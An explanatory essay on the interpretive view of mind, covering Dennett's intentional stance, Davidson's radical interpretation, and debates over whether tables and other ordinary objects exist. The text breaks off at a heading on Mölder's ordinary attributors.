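# Preferences and Mental States as Interpretations of Physical Systems

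## What the view says and what it denies

The interpretive view of mind is a family of positions in philosophy about how beliefs, wants and feelings fit into a physical world. Suppose a woman gets up from her desk, crosses the room and pushes a window closed. Someone with a complete physics could describe this as particle motion, without using the words "belief" or "want". Cold air meets skin, ions cross the membranes of nerve cells, muscle fibres contract, and a pane of glass swings through a quarter of a circle. A colleague at the next desk could just say that she wants the window shut. This leaves out nearly everything in the physicist's account, but it lets the colleague predict things that the physicist could predict only with an enormous calculation, such as that the woman will get up again if somebody reopens the window, or ask for help if the latch sticks.

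On the interpretive view, the physical and mental descriptions are of the same event. "She wants the window shut" is a way of grouping and predicting what the particles do, and the want is not an additional basic property alongside mass and charge.

### The basic terms

Something is fundamental if it is part of basic physics and is not made up of or determined by anything else. Electric charge is a good candidate. A higher-level concept groups many different physical arrangements together and leaves out most of their detail. For example, the word "thunderstorm" applies to many storms, though no two have the same arrangement of molecules.

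Propositional attitudes are mental states directed at a state of affairs, such as believing that it is raining or wanting the window to be shut. A preference is a comparative attitude, such as wanting the window shut rather than open. An attribution is the colleague's claim that the woman has such a state, and an interpretation is the rule the colleague uses to get from her movements to goals and meanings.

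Phenomenal consciousness is the felt side of experience, such as the chill on the woman's arms. Definitions of it tend to assume a theory. To avoid contested metaphysics, Schwitzgebel (2016) defined the term by example. His positive examples are sensory experiences, mental images, vivid emotions and dreams, and his negative examples are the release of growth hormone, standing intentions and knowledge that a person is not currently using. Phenomenal consciousness is whatever feature the first group most obviously has and the second lacks. Brian Tomasik, who writes about which beings can suffer, quotes these examples in *Dissolving Confusion about Consciousness*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering. He accepts the method but not all the classifications, since he thinks the brain systems that control hormone release might be about as sentient as a snail.

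Physicalism is the thesis that everything is physical, or at least stands in some suitably close relation to the physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) explains this relation with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. A dot-matrix picture can be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and gaps, and two pictures cannot differ in symmetry unless they differ in their dots. Philosophers say the symmetry *supervenes* on the dots. On this model, physicalism means that any world that duplicates ours in every physical respect duplicates it in every respect, including minds.

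That formula is slightly too weak. Facts about the set whose only member is Socrates supervene on facts about Socrates, but a set is a very different kind of thing from a man. A dualist could likewise grant that the physical facts necessitate the mental ones and still hold that the two are distinct. Most physicalists have conceded the point and looked for a stronger relation, but they haven't agreed on one.

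Functionalism is the view that a state counts as a given kind of mental state because of what it does, whatever it is made of. The Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017) compares minds to watches, since anything that does the job of a watch is a watch, whether it runs on springs or quartz. Functionalism allows for multiple realization, in which different physical states can realize the same mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* uses pain as its standard example. Many philosophers think that creatures could be in the same kind of pain even if their physical states had nothing in common when described physically.

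*Multiple Realizability*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives a less contentious example from computing, the "copy" command, which runs on many kinds of hardware although no single physical process occurs in all of them. According to the entry, most theorists treat it as an empirical question whether a given kind is physically realized in more than one way. Memory probably is, but water is not, since all water is H2O.

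### Three claims of rising strength

A philosopher who calls mental states interpretations of physical systems may be making any of three claims.

1. *Not fundamental.* Beliefs, wants and feelings do not belong to the basic inventory of physics.
2. *Fit.* Whether a system has a given mental state depends on how well an interpretation that assigns it that state fits the system.
3. *No further fact.* Once we know how well each interpretation fits, nothing remains to be found out about whether the system *really* has the state.

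It is easy to argue for the weakest and then talk as if one had established the strongest, so it matters who accepts what.

Nearly all physicalists accept that mental states are not fundamental. The claim is little more than physicalism applied to the mind, and it does not settle what mental states are. The essay *Consciousness, Emergence, and the Limits of Poetic Naturalism* gives a typical version, that thoughts, desires and conscious experience seem to be properties of whole systems and not of their microphysical parts.

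Interpretivists make the fit claim. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne finds their position in the writings of Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, and states it in terms of an Ideal Interpreter, an imaginary human being who never misreads her evidence. On this view, a subject believes that it is raining if and only if such an interpreter, suitably informed, would be disposed to attribute that belief to the subject. Philosophers are supposed to be able to know this by reflection alone.

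Two restrictions keep the formula from being empty. The interpreter may start with facts about the subject's movements and surroundings, even sweating and blinking, but not with a list of the subject's thoughts. We also may not stipulate that she is infallible about those thoughts.

If the fit claim is true, beliefs are not fundamental either. Byrne gives an argument for this, while warning that neither Dennett nor Davidson makes it. The interpreter would not judge two people differently unless they or their surroundings differed physically, and her judgments match the facts about what people believe. So two people cannot differ in their beliefs unless they or their surroundings differ physically.

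The fit claim does not entail that there is no further fact. As Byrne points out, "if and only if" holds in both directions and does not make either side more basic. The interpreter also has beliefs, so an account that uses her beliefs to explain ours cannot explain what belief in general consists in. A person could therefore accept all of the Ideal Interpreter's verdicts and still ask what makes them correct.

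Dennett's own formulations are bolder. In "True Believers" (1979), which Byrne quotes, he made the no-further-fact claim, though only about propositional attitudes. He held that really believing something is no more than having that belief figure in the interpretation that best predicts one's behaviour.

Tomasik extends the view to feelings. In an essay on sentience on his website Reducing Suffering, he writes that "emotions are concepts that we attribute to physical systems", and he denies that consciousness involves any property beyond the physics. This step is much more contested. A want could conceivably be nothing more than what it leads a person to do, but a pain seems to be something more than the wincing. The forum post *No Ghost in the Machine* defends a closely related view but calls it "somewhat unpopular".

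### A short history

Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) attacked the picture of the mind as a hidden thing that drives the body, and treated much talk of belief and desire as talk about what people are disposed to do. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a translator who meets an unknown language and has only the speakers' behaviour as evidence. He argued that this behaviour does not single out one correct translation. Davidson did most to bring supervenience into the philosophy of mind, in 1970. Three years later he described a "radical interpreter" who approaches a speaker's words much as a scientifically minded visitor would in an utterly strange land. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett coined the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Tomasik came to the subject from ethics. Until 2009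 he thought there was a real gap between brain processes and experience, but long conversations with his friend Carl Shulman changed his mind. His essays, which he does not present as original, apply ideas like Dennett's to the question of whose suffering counts.

### The rival positions

Dualists reject even the weakest of the three claims, or at least its spirit. Substance dualists hold that minds are non-physical things. Property dualists hold that a person is a physical thing with some properties that are wholly distinct from the physical ones. Panpsychists hold that mind is present in all matter, and on the usual versions of their view, some form of experience is fundamental.

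Identity theorists agree that mental states are not fundamental but see no role for interpretation. They hold that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. In the textbook example, pain is the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre, so whether someone is in pain is a fact about their anatomy. The standard objection, called multiple realization, is that an animal with different nerves could presumably still feel pain. A more cautious version of the theory identifies each particular pain with some particular physical event, a claim weak enough for a property dualist to accept, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

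Realists about inner representations, most famously Jerry Fodor, think that a belief is a structure in the head that carries a content, somewhat as a stored sentence does. An interpreter may read the structure correctly or incorrectly, but her reading does not help make the belief what it is. Lewis was not an interpretivist either, although he too wrote about interpreting a stranger from scratch. Byrne quotes Lewis's explanation that he was asking how the other facts determine the facts about someone's beliefs, not how we could find out what that person believes.

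Fictionalists hold that talk of beliefs is strictly speaking false but a useful pretence. Dennett's 1971 paper comes close to this in places. He writes that we may find it necessary to treat a chess computer "as if it had beliefs and desires", and that the predictions are the same whether we call what we ascribe to it beliefs or "Intentional whatnots". Byrne finds the paper's position obscure on this point, and dates the clear interpretivist statements from 1978 onwards.

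Eliminativists want to retire ordinary mental concepts in favour of better ones. Tomasik applies this label to himself in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* (2014), though he adds that his version does not say that consciousness fails to exist, only that more specific descriptions of what brains do would serve us better. (By 2015 he was leaning towards dropping the word altogether.)

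Tomasik also argues that reductionism, eliminativism and panpsychism differ mainly in wording. He compares them with three ways of treating *élan vital*, the supposed force of life. One can redefine it as the properties that living things have, abandon it as imprecise, or find traces of it in everything. He can cite David Chalmers, a leading opponent of both reductionism and eliminativism, who regards the difference between functionalist and eliminativist materialism as terminological. The argument applies less well to panpsychism. Tomasik's panpsychism is a poetic way of describing computation, but a panpsychist who believes that an electron has an inner feel that physics leaves out is asserting something Tomasik denies.

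### Attributed but not made up

The colleague can be wrong about what the woman wants, although the word "attribute" can suggest that the colleague gives her the want, as one gives somebody a nickname. If the colleague had said that the woman wanted the window open, she would have expected the woman to leave it alone, and her prediction would have been wrong however sincere she was.

Byrne draws a parallel with ethics. Suppose a state of affairs is good if and only if an ideally impartial human observer would judge it good. Somebody from a very different society who disagrees with that observer is then mistaken. If we tie the standard to human beings as they actually are, the moral facts would have been the same even if our judgements had been different. The Ideal Interpreter likewise sets a standard that any actual interpreter can fail to meet. Dennett distinguished his position from a relativist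 one he called "interpretationism", on which whether a person has a belief is like whether a person has style.

Dennett also wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. He says the decision to adopt the strategy of treating it as an agent is pragmatic, and that a chess player may refuse to treat the computer this way. But the computer will still checkmate a player who refuses, and the predictor's choice does not determine whether the strategy works.

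For feelings, Tomasik leaves more to the person making the attribution. In his essay on Reducing Suffering, he compares "consciousness" with "justice". He argues that people disagree about what each word should cover, but once they fix a meaning, how just a society is, or how conscious a mind is, becomes a factual matter. He lets moral concern help fix the meaning. Facts about the brain still constrain the answer, but part of it is a choice, so the safeguard against invention is weaker than the one Byrne describes for belief.

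"Not fundamental" also does not mean "unreal". The symmetry of Lewis's picture is only a pattern in its dots, yet the picture really is symmetrical. Tomasik sometimes writes as though everything above basic physics were fiction, but in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay he retracts the word as too strong. He says there that consciousness is a fiction only in the sense that nations and tables are, as a construction that organises real physical differences. Calling a table a fiction in that sense does not make it any less real. Guala observes in *Are preferences for real?* that most contemporary philosophers are realists about tables and chairs, and he asks whether preferences have as good a claim to be real.

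## Tables and chairs as higher-level things

Comparing minds to furniture helps only if furniture is the easier case, but philosophers disagree about furniture too, and several have argued that there are no tables.

A table is a concrete object with a mass and a position. Philosophers call numbers abstract because they have neither. The concept of a table is abstract in a different sense, because it leaves out details. Someone who hears only that there is a table in the next room can expect a raised flat surface that will hold a plate, but does not know whether it is oak or steel, how many legs it has, or who made it. The word "table" also still applies after a carpenter planes a millimetre off the top, even though the object has changed.

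### Eddington's two tables

The astronomer Arthur Eddington (1928) began *The nature of the physical world* by saying that he had drawn up his chairs to his two tables. One was the familiar table, which is coloured, fairly permanent and above all substantial. The other was the table that physics describes, which is mostly empty space. Electric charges rush about in it, but their combined bulk is less than a million-millionth of the table's. It holds up a sheet of paper because the particles keep striking the paper's underside. Ernest Rutherford had shown in 1911 that an atom's positive charge sits in a tiny nucleus, and Eddington thought this upset common sense more than Einstein's work on space and time did. He wrote that without the empty space, a man's protons and electrons would form a speck just visible with a magnifying glass.

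Eddington claimed that physics had shown the scientific table to be "the only one which is really there". But he then imagined a reader asking whether the familiar and scientific worlds were two interpretations of the same world. He agreed that they were "ultimately to be identified after some fashion", though he did not think that identifying them was the physicist's job.

If "solid" means that elbows and paper do not go through, the familiar table is solid, and Eddington grants that the scientific table stops them just as well. Physics overturned an explanation of why tables are solid, namely that continuous stuff fills them from edge to edge. So there seems to be one table with two descriptions, just as the woman closing the window was one event with two descriptions.

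### Two arguments that there are no tables

In 1979 the philosopher Peter Unger argued that there is nothing for the familiar description to describe. Applied to a table, his reasoning goes like this:

1. Any table consists of a finite number of atoms.
2. A single atom is not a table.
3. Taking away one atom, in the way that disturbs the rest least, never turns a table into something that is not a table.

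One argument against the existence of tables starts by supposing that there is one in the dining room. Removing one atom from a table always leaves a table, so if we removed its atoms one at a time, the last atom would still be a table. A single atom is not a table, so the supposition is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects* (2011) runs the argument in the other direction, adding atoms one at a time to something too small to be a stone.

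Unger allowed that there are physical objects of various shapes and sizes, including one exactly where we take the table to be. He denied only that any of them is a piece of furniture, because he thought the words for furniture were defective. In *Why There Are No People* he illustrated the defect with an invented word, "nacknick". Under his instructions for using it, one object is a nacknick, another is not, and anything that differs only minutely in shape from a nacknick is also a nacknick. A series of minute changes leads from the first object to the second, so the instructions contradict each other and nothing can satisfy them. Unger thought that our ordinary words, including "person", had the same defect.

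Most replies reject Unger's premise that taking away one atom can never make the difference between a table and something that is not a table. The difficulty is rejecting it without having to say which atom makes the difference. *Mereological Nihilism and Puzzles about Material Objects* describes the position of epistemicists, who accept that stones begin at an exact number of atoms but say we cannot know the number. Supervaluationists hold that a word like "table" has a range of candidate precise meanings, none of which is definitely *the* meaning. On every candidate, some object in the series is the last table, so Unger's premise is false. But which object is last depends on the candidate, and when an object counts as a table on some candidates and not on others, "this is a table" is neither true nor false. *Nostalgia for the ordinary* (1979), a direct reply to Unger, also gives up the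 principle that every statement has a truth value.

Unger's defenders answer that there is still a sharp border between the last object that is truly a table and the first for which there is no answer to whether it is a table. This is a real problem, but it arises for every vague word, including "bald", and few people have concluded from it that nobody is bald.

Trenton Merricks argues from causes. Merricks, in *Do Ordinary Objects Exist?*, starts with a pair of gloves that makes a scale register twelve ounces. Nobody needs to suppose that a third object, the pair, presses on the scale, since each glove weighs six ounces and together they account for the reading. But the left glove consists of a leather shell, a wool lining and some thread, and between them these do everything that the glove supposedly does. The same reasoning applies to the thread, and so on down to the smallest things that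 cause anything, which he calls atoms for convenience. For a table, the argument has these steps:

1. Whatever a table causes, atoms arranged tablewise also cause.
2. The table plays no part in how the atoms do it. It is not one of them, it does not act alongside them as a partner, and neither makes the other act.
3. So a table would be causally redundant, and necessarily so.
4. Our everyday reasons for believing in tables, such as seeing them, all depend on what tables cause. The atoms fully explain those effects, so the reasons are no good.
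5. We should deny the existence of physical objects that would necessarily be redundant, especially if we have no good everyday reason to believe in them.

In *Précis of Objects and Persons*, Merricks (2003) says that atoms are "arranged statuewise" when, roughly, they would compose a statue if statues existed. "Tablewise" works the same way. He accepts that ordinary beliefs about chairs are false, but says they are "nearly as good as true" for practical purposes.

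The weak point is the advice to deny whatever is redundant. To support it, Merricks imagines people who believe in an object that heats your kettle whenever the stove does, though it shares no parts with the stove. We would rightly refuse to believe in it. But a table is not independent of its atoms, as this object is of the stove, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can hold that double causation is harmless when the two causes are as closely connected as a table and its atoms. Merricks can still insist that believing in the table adds an object without explaining anything more.

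### Whether atoms arranged tablewise are enough

Amie Thomasson denies that the table is an additional thing beyond its atoms in any sense that should worry us. In *Easy Ontology*, she argues that we can settle many disputes about existence by combining an uncontroversial truth with a conceptual one. Here the uncontroversial truth, which Merricks accepts, is that there are atoms arranged tablewise. The conceptual truth is that if there are atoms arranged tablewise, there is a table, and it follows that there is a table.

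The argument depends on this conditional, which Thomasson defends by explaining how words get their reference. Suppose an archaeologist digs up an unfamiliar tool and calls it a "woodpick". Her word could have referred to the handle, to the surface facing her, or to tools in general. It refers to woodpicks because she associates certain *application conditions* with it, which settle when the word applies. The application conditions for "table" are met once the atoms are in place. Similarly, someone who has seen a left glove and the matching right glove, and asks whether there is also a pair, has not understood the word "pair".

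This approach also offers a reply to Unger. According to a review of Thomasson's *Ordinary Objects* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she traces the blurred edges of tables to vagueness in our representations, so the only vagueness we have to accept in the world is harmless.

Critics have disputed the claim that a suitable arrangement of atoms is enough for there to be a table or statue. Merricks denies that "there are statues" *means* that some atoms are arranged statuewise, though Thomasson needs only that the arrangement suffices. Others say that ordinary speakers require the atoms to compose an object, not just to be arranged, to which defenders of her view reply that the conditions for applying "object" are also easy to meet. Raab's *The Unbearable Circularity of Easy Ontology* (2021) argues that for the most basic terms we can state such conditions only circularly, and that the whole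 approach therefore fails. deRosset's *Analyticity and Ontology* argues that adding tables to a theory might make it less economical even if the entailment holds, since a theory can entail that something exists and still be more economical than one that also asserts it.

The interpretive view of mind can leave much of this open, because the comparison requires only that tables are not fundamental, which most people who believe in tables accept. Korman (2023), in *Why Care About What There Is?*, argues that whether tables exist is still worth debating. Even Merricks has to distinguish between someone who calls the thing in the dining room a table and someone who calls it a waterfall, which he does by saying that the first belief is nearly as good as true.

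### The exception for persons

Some philosophers deny that tables exist but accept that people do. In 1990, Peter van Inwagen asked when several things compose a further thing, and answered that they do only when their activities constitute a life. On this view, the atoms in a cat compose a cat, but the atoms in a table compose nothing. He thought this was the best answer on which he existed and was a physical thing, and that it avoided various problems with the alternatives.

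Merricks makes his exception because he thinks that people cause things by having conscious mental states, and that their atoms do not determine whether those states are present. His atoms other than those in his left index finger do not compose a conscious being, he says, or there would be two conscious beings in his chair. But if the finger were destroyed and the other atoms stayed exactly as they were, those atoms would compose Merricks, who is conscious. Nothing would have changed in them or in their arrangement, so, if being conscious is an intrinsic matter, consciousness does not supervene on the atoms. A person can then cause things that the atoms have not already caused.

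This way of keeping people gives up the supervenience that physicalists take as their starting point, which is a serious and avoidable loss. A desk minus one molecule raises the same puzzle, since it seems to have everything a desk needs, yet there is only one desk in the room. A common reply is that no large part of a desk counts as a desk. If the same holds for conscious beings, then whether some atoms compose one depends partly on what is attached to them, and the finger example gives no reason to reject supervenience. Dorr (2002), in *Merricks on the existence of human organisms*, adds that replacing "baseball" with "human organism" turns the argument against baseballs into an argument against people, so Merricks has to explain why only one of them works.

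A philosopher who thinks minds are higher-level in the way tables are cannot use Merricks's exception, because it relies on mental powers that the physical facts do not determine. If his causal argument shows that her table does not exist, it also shows that she does not. She could adopt van Inwagen's exception, but it covers all living things, including oak trees, which presumably have no beliefs.

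### Comparing tables with beliefs

Easy examples hide how tables and beliefs might differ, so awkward ones are better. In his essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik puts a picture of an ordinary table beside one of a rock on a beach, and asks whether the rock is a table while people are eating a picnic off it. A second example is a chair from a doll's house, and a third is a museum chair roped off so nobody can sit on it.

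Basic physics has no term for tables or chairs, and none for wanting the window shut. This similarity is not very significant, because basic physics has no term for thunderstorms either.

All three also belong to kinds whose members can be made of different materials. Tables can be wooden or metal, and the rock is a table that nobody made. The doll's-house chair could be plastic or matchwood. This freedom of material belongs to the kind rather than the individual. If the museum's chair is on display because a famous novelist wrote in it, an exact copy in new wood would be just as much a chair, but it would not be the exhibit. Beliefs vary at least as much as tables do. A grandmother in Finland and a schoolboy in Peru can both believe that the moon causes the tides without having a single sentence in common, or presumably a pattern of nerve cells.

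The rock is a borderline case because it has the right use but the wrong origin, and the doll's-house chair is one because it has the right shape but the wrong size. The museum chair is not borderline. Beliefs can be borderline too. A man who packs an umbrella but leaves his washing on the line neither clearly believes nor clearly doubts that it will rain. Whether feelings can be borderline is much more controversial. Tomasik also suggests that everything is a table to some tiny degree, even an atom, since atoms and tables both have mass and both recoil when something hits them. But every object has these traits, so they don't make an atom more like a table than like anything else. We could reject this suggestion and still accept that there are borderline cases.

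These cases are most useful for working out what it means to define something by its function. "Function" can mean what a thing is doing now, what it can do, or what somebody made it to do. Picnickers are using the rock and it serves them well, but nobody designed it. Nobody is using the museum chair, but it would still bear a person's weight, and a joiner made it for sitting on. The doll's-house chair would break under a person, and its maker meant it to look like a chair.

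Each of these has a mental counterpart. Most of a person's beliefs are like the museum chair, available but not in use. She would use her belief that Lima is in Peru if someone asked, for example, but she is not using it now. An actor playing a jealous husband is closer to the doll's-house chair, because he looks jealous but his state has few of the effects of jealousy. The rock corresponds to a system that behaves just as if it preferred one outcome to another, though neither design nor learning gave it that preference. Functionalists who care only about what a state does will count this as a preference, while those who think origins matter will hesitate.

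Whether the rock is a table depends more on use and surroundings than whether the other objects are chairs. The rock becomes a table, if it does, when the picnickers unpack, and stops being one when they leave, though nothing inside it has changed. The museum chair was a chair before the museum bought it and would still be one in a skip. The doll's-house chair falls between them, since the same piece of plastic on a bracelet would be a charm. Beliefs also depend on surroundings. Two men could be in exactly similar internal states while each looks at a different one of two identical twins, and each would have a belief about the twin in front of him. Usually, though, a belief or want is more like the museum chair than the rock. For example, a woman who wants the window shut still wants it shut after her colleague leaves the room.

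Our interests determine which categories we use, but not whether the rock is flat. We have the word "table" because we eat and write at raised surfaces, and creatures that grazed might never have needed it. We have no everyday word for a *klable*, the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of an object that is your kitchen table every morning and your living-room table every afternoon. The relevant interests are the picnickers' for the rock, a child's for the doll's-house chair and a curator's for the museum chair. None of these objects has interests of its own. We have words like "want" because we are interested in predicting one another, but the woman at the window also has interests of her own, and her preference is one of them.

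### Where the comparison breaks down

A table is an object, whereas a belief is a state that something is in. (Dennett's favourite comparison for beliefs is with centres of gravity, which aren't objects like tables either.) The table corresponds to the person who has the belief, and the belief corresponds to something like the table's being wobbly. So arguments about when atoms compose a table bear on whether there are people, but don't settle whether those people have beliefs. For states, the closest argument to Merricks's causal argument is one he rejects, associated with Jaegwon Kim, on which brain events leave mental states nothing to cause.

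Beliefs also have content. The colleague believes that the window is open, and she is mistaken if it is shut. A wobbly table may be a bad table, but it isn't mistaken about anything. Preferences can't be false, but they are also directed at something, and the world can fail to match them. The account of tables so far doesn't explain how a physical system can be about something, such as a window.

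Tomasik makes the comparison in a dialogue. Alice is certain that she has a table in her dining room, but thinks that its legs and flat top can't explain its "tableness", an extra property with no physical effects. Brian tells her that her brain produces the answer "table" at once, and that she mistakes the strength of this response for a feature of the table. One of Tomasik's friends objected that chairs and pain differ in a further way. Nobody has the concept of a chair without the concept of stuff arranged chairwise, he said, but people knew about pain long before they knew about brains. Tomasik replied that a two-year-old can have a rough idea of a chair before knowing what wood is or how to count the legs.

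That is a fair answer about how we learn. But Brian explains an illusion about a table by pointing to something in Alice's mind. If the supposed illusion is about her mind, the explanation has to come from the same place as the thing it explains, and the table example doesn't show how that would work. Tomasik partly concedes this, saying that people's sense of having subjective experience needs its own explanation, which he expects neuroscience to supply.

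Finally, tables do not interpret anything, so explaining what tables are in terms of how people classify objects is not circular. Interpreters who attribute beliefs, however, have beliefs themselves, which was the difficulty Byrne raised for explaining belief in terms of an interpreter's judgements. One defence of ordinary objects holds that we should interpret English speakers charitably, so that most of what they say is true, and that since they say there are statues, there are statues. This argument assumes that speakers have beliefs and mean things by their words.

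## How beliefs and desires are attributed

The colleague's only evidence that the woman wants the window shut is the woman's movements, the temperature of the room and a general idea of what people are like. Dennett and Davidson each described how an observer could use such evidence to attribute beliefs and desires. Dennett's observer starts from what a creature needs, and Davidson's starts from the sentences a speaker accepts.

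### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett imagines playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. He describes three ways to predict it, which he calls stances.

From the *physical stance*, the player uses the laws of nature and the machine's physical state to trace the energy of each keystroke through the circuits until the computer prints its reply. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables. People mostly take the physical stance when something has gone wrong, such as when they predict that a computer won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

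From the *design stance*, she makes predictions from her knowledge of the program and assumes that every part will work as designed, whatever it is made of. The parts can be as large as a routine that proposes strategies or as small as a transistor. Someone who strikes a match and expects a flame is also taking the design stance. These predictions fail when a part malfunctions.

By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. A player could still predict a program's moves by taking the *intentional stance*. She assumes that the program is well designed for winning and asks what the best move would be, given its goals (checkmate, capturing pieces), the rules, and its information. This information includes the position of the pieces, and perhaps her weakness for exchanging knights for bishops. Dennett thinks it is a small step to call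 the information "beliefs" and the goals "desires". The method fails if the program has a flaw, if no single move is best, or if the player is not good enough to find the best one.

The makers of a chess computer have already settled its goals. To show how to proceed when nobody has, Dennett imagines visiting a distant planet where things move about, multiply and seem to react to their surroundings. If natural selection has shaped them, an observer can take these steps:

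1. Find out what endangers and what sustains creatures with their constitution.
2. Work out which goals would best serve their survival and reproduction, and how much weight each should have. Attribute these as desires.
3. Work out what useful information their senses could give them. Attribute this as beliefs.
4. Predict whatever action would be appropriate to those beliefs and desires.

We do the same with a mouse that can see a cat on its left and cheese on its right. We assume it has noticed both and wants to eat and avoid danger, so we predict it will go right. If it went left, we would first ask whether it had failed to see the cat or was unusually hungry before doubting that it was behaving rationally.

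In this procedure, the beliefs we attribute depend on the desires we attribute, and vice versa. A man standing under a tree seems to believe that it is raining, but only if he wants to stay dry. His standing there is also evidence that he wants to stay dry, but only if he believes that the tree will shelter him. Asking him helps only if he wants to tell the truth. Dennett handles this by assuming that creatures generally have the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances. His phrase "optimal design" overstates what natural selection achieves, since it produces many makeshift creatures, but the procedure requires only that creatures usually respond sensibly to common events.

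The behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner hoped to avoid attributing beliefs and desires by finding laws that connect physical stimuli with bodily movements. Dennett asks us to imagine a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose for food. If it had learned only a series of movements, it would miss the bar when the bar was moved an inch further away. Dennett expects it to take a fifth step. Saying that the mouse wants food and believes that pressing the bar will bring it covers both situations, while a description of the original movements covers only the first.

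But predicting behaviour in this way does not explain it. Dennett would bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. He would make the same bet about Martian mathematicians, so he would learn nothing about how human brains do arithmetic by winning it. He compares using terms like "message" in a theory of the brain to taking out a loan. A scientist who calls a nerve impulse a message assumes that something in the brain can understand it, and eventually has to explain that understanding without assuming another intelligent reader.

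### Davidson's radical interpreter

Davidson's radical interpreter begins without knowing what a speaker means or believes. Ellis explains in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* that people accept a sentence as true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe, so the interpreter needs to know one to work out the other. Suppose a man accepts the sentence "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. He may mean that there is a rabbit, but if he thinks that rabbits are spirits, he may mean that there is a spirit.

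Davidson borrowed a solution from Frank Ramsey's work on decision theory. Someone's choice between two bets depends both on how likely she thinks each outcome is and on how much she wants it, and Ramsey's method holds one of these fixed while solving for the other. The radical interpreter holds belief fixed:

1. She records which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances.
2. She assumes that he mostly believes what she believes about their surroundings, and that his beliefs mostly fit together. This is the *principle of charity*.
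3. She solves for meaning. If rain is what regularly leads him to accept "Es regnet", she takes the sentence to mean that it is raining.
4. She uses the words she has learned in this way to work out sentences about things that neither of them can see.
5. Where assuming agreement would make his behaviour irrational, she attributes a mistake to him instead.

Suppose that on a dry morning the speaker says "Es regnet" and reaches for his umbrella while a gardener's hose sprays his window. The interpreter does better to keep her translation, "It is raining," and say that he falsely believes it is raining. If she took the sentence to mean that water is hitting the glass, the umbrella and all his earlier uses of the sentence would make less sense. Davidson thought that the concept of belief serves mainly to account for such gaps between what people hold true and what is true.

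He also thought that an interpreter has no alternative to charity. Two people can disagree about whether whales are fish only if they agree on a good deal about whales. If a speaker shared almost none of the interpreter's beliefs, the interpreter could never find out what they disagreed about.

The procedure's starting evidence is partly mental, because holding a sentence true is a mental state. Byrne sees no good reason to let the interpreter know about this state but not about the speaker's beliefs and meanings. It is also unclear why a procedure that hardly anyone carries out should reveal what belief is. Davidson once claimed that all understanding of another's speech involves radical interpretation, but Ellis reports that Davidson later gave this up. Ellis finds that Davidson's account depends from the start on assuming that minds are open to interpretation, and that Davidson offers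 little independent argument for this.

### Whether thought requires language

Davidson concluded that only creatures that communicate can think. One of his reasons concerns what a thought is about. A child's response to a table has many causes, including the table, the light coming from it and the stimulation of the child's eyes. Davidson argued that the child is thinking about the table, and not one of these nearer causes, because the table is the common cause of the child's response and the response of someone interpreting the child. He called this arrangement *triangulation*, and argued that for a creature on its own, nothing determines which cause it is thinking about.

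His other reason, given in "Thought and Talk" (1975), is that a believer must understand that she could be mistaken, and so must have the concept of belief. He thought we acquire that concept by interpreting speakers, when we have to separate what they hold true from what is true.

Dennett's procedure requires neither. He attributes beliefs to the mouse based on its needs, senses and behaviour, and he hedges when the behaviour is inflexible. For example, a newly hatched duckling follows the first moving thing it sees, and he would say that it "believes" this thing is its mother only with heavy quotation marks. The mouse's needs also help to settle that its belief is about a cat rather than a pattern of light on its retina, because cats eat mice. For Dennett, speech is further evidence, because speakers can tell us what they believe.

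Davidson's requirement that believers have the concept of belief seems too strong. A toddler who looks under the bed for her shoe presumably believes that it might be there, even if she has no concept of belief. Davidson could reply that she is only disposed to behave as if she believed it, but he would then have to explain what a belief adds to that disposition.

### Testing the ideal interpreter

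Both procedures need someone to carry them out. In Byrne's formula, this is the Ideal Interpreter, whose verdicts are supposed to match exactly what people believe. Byrne distinguishes two versions of her. The Homely Interpreter, whom he finds in Dennett, uses our everyday methods without lapses and has to watch her subject, if only through hidden cameras. Davidson's Radical Interpreter can work from a complete set of data without leaving her laboratory.

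Byrne then describes believers whom the Homely Interpreter would get wrong. One emits rays that confuse any interpreter who comes near. Another is too small to see. A third believes, on overwhelming evidence, that nobody is observing him, but would change his mind if anybody were. These cases are far-fetched, but they count against the formula because it is meant to hold in every possible case.

In his most damaging example, you notice a rabbit in the grass while walking in the woods, think "a rabbit", give no sign of having seen it, and forget it before you get home. You certainly believed there was a rabbit in the grass, because you could have told a rabbit hunter where it was if you had met one a minute later. But an interpreter who knows only what you actually did has no reason to attribute that belief to you. Even finding an image of the rabbit on your retina would not guarantee that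 the interpreter got your belief right.

The obvious fix is to tell the interpreter what you would have done in other circumstances. Byrne objects that no ordinary observer or visiting anthropologist knows this, so the interpreter would no longer be the kind of person whose methods made the view attractive. An idealised English speaker moved to China also might not be able to learn Chinese by everyday methods, and without the language she would miss many of the beliefs people there hold.

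Under a weaker formula, the interpreter may miss some beliefs, but the attributions she makes are always correct. Byrne thinks this fails too. A man may look at a cup, say that there is a cup on the table and reach for it when the tea is ready, all while secretly suspecting a trick. To rule this out, the interpreter would again need to know what he would do in situations that never arise.

These objections refute the claim that an observer using ordinary methods could always discover what someone believes. They are less effective against the claim that what someone believes depends on which interpretation fits her. An interpretation that includes the belief about the rabbit fits the walker better than one that omits it, because it fits what she would have told the hunter, even if no one can know what she would have said.

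### Mölder's ordinary attributors

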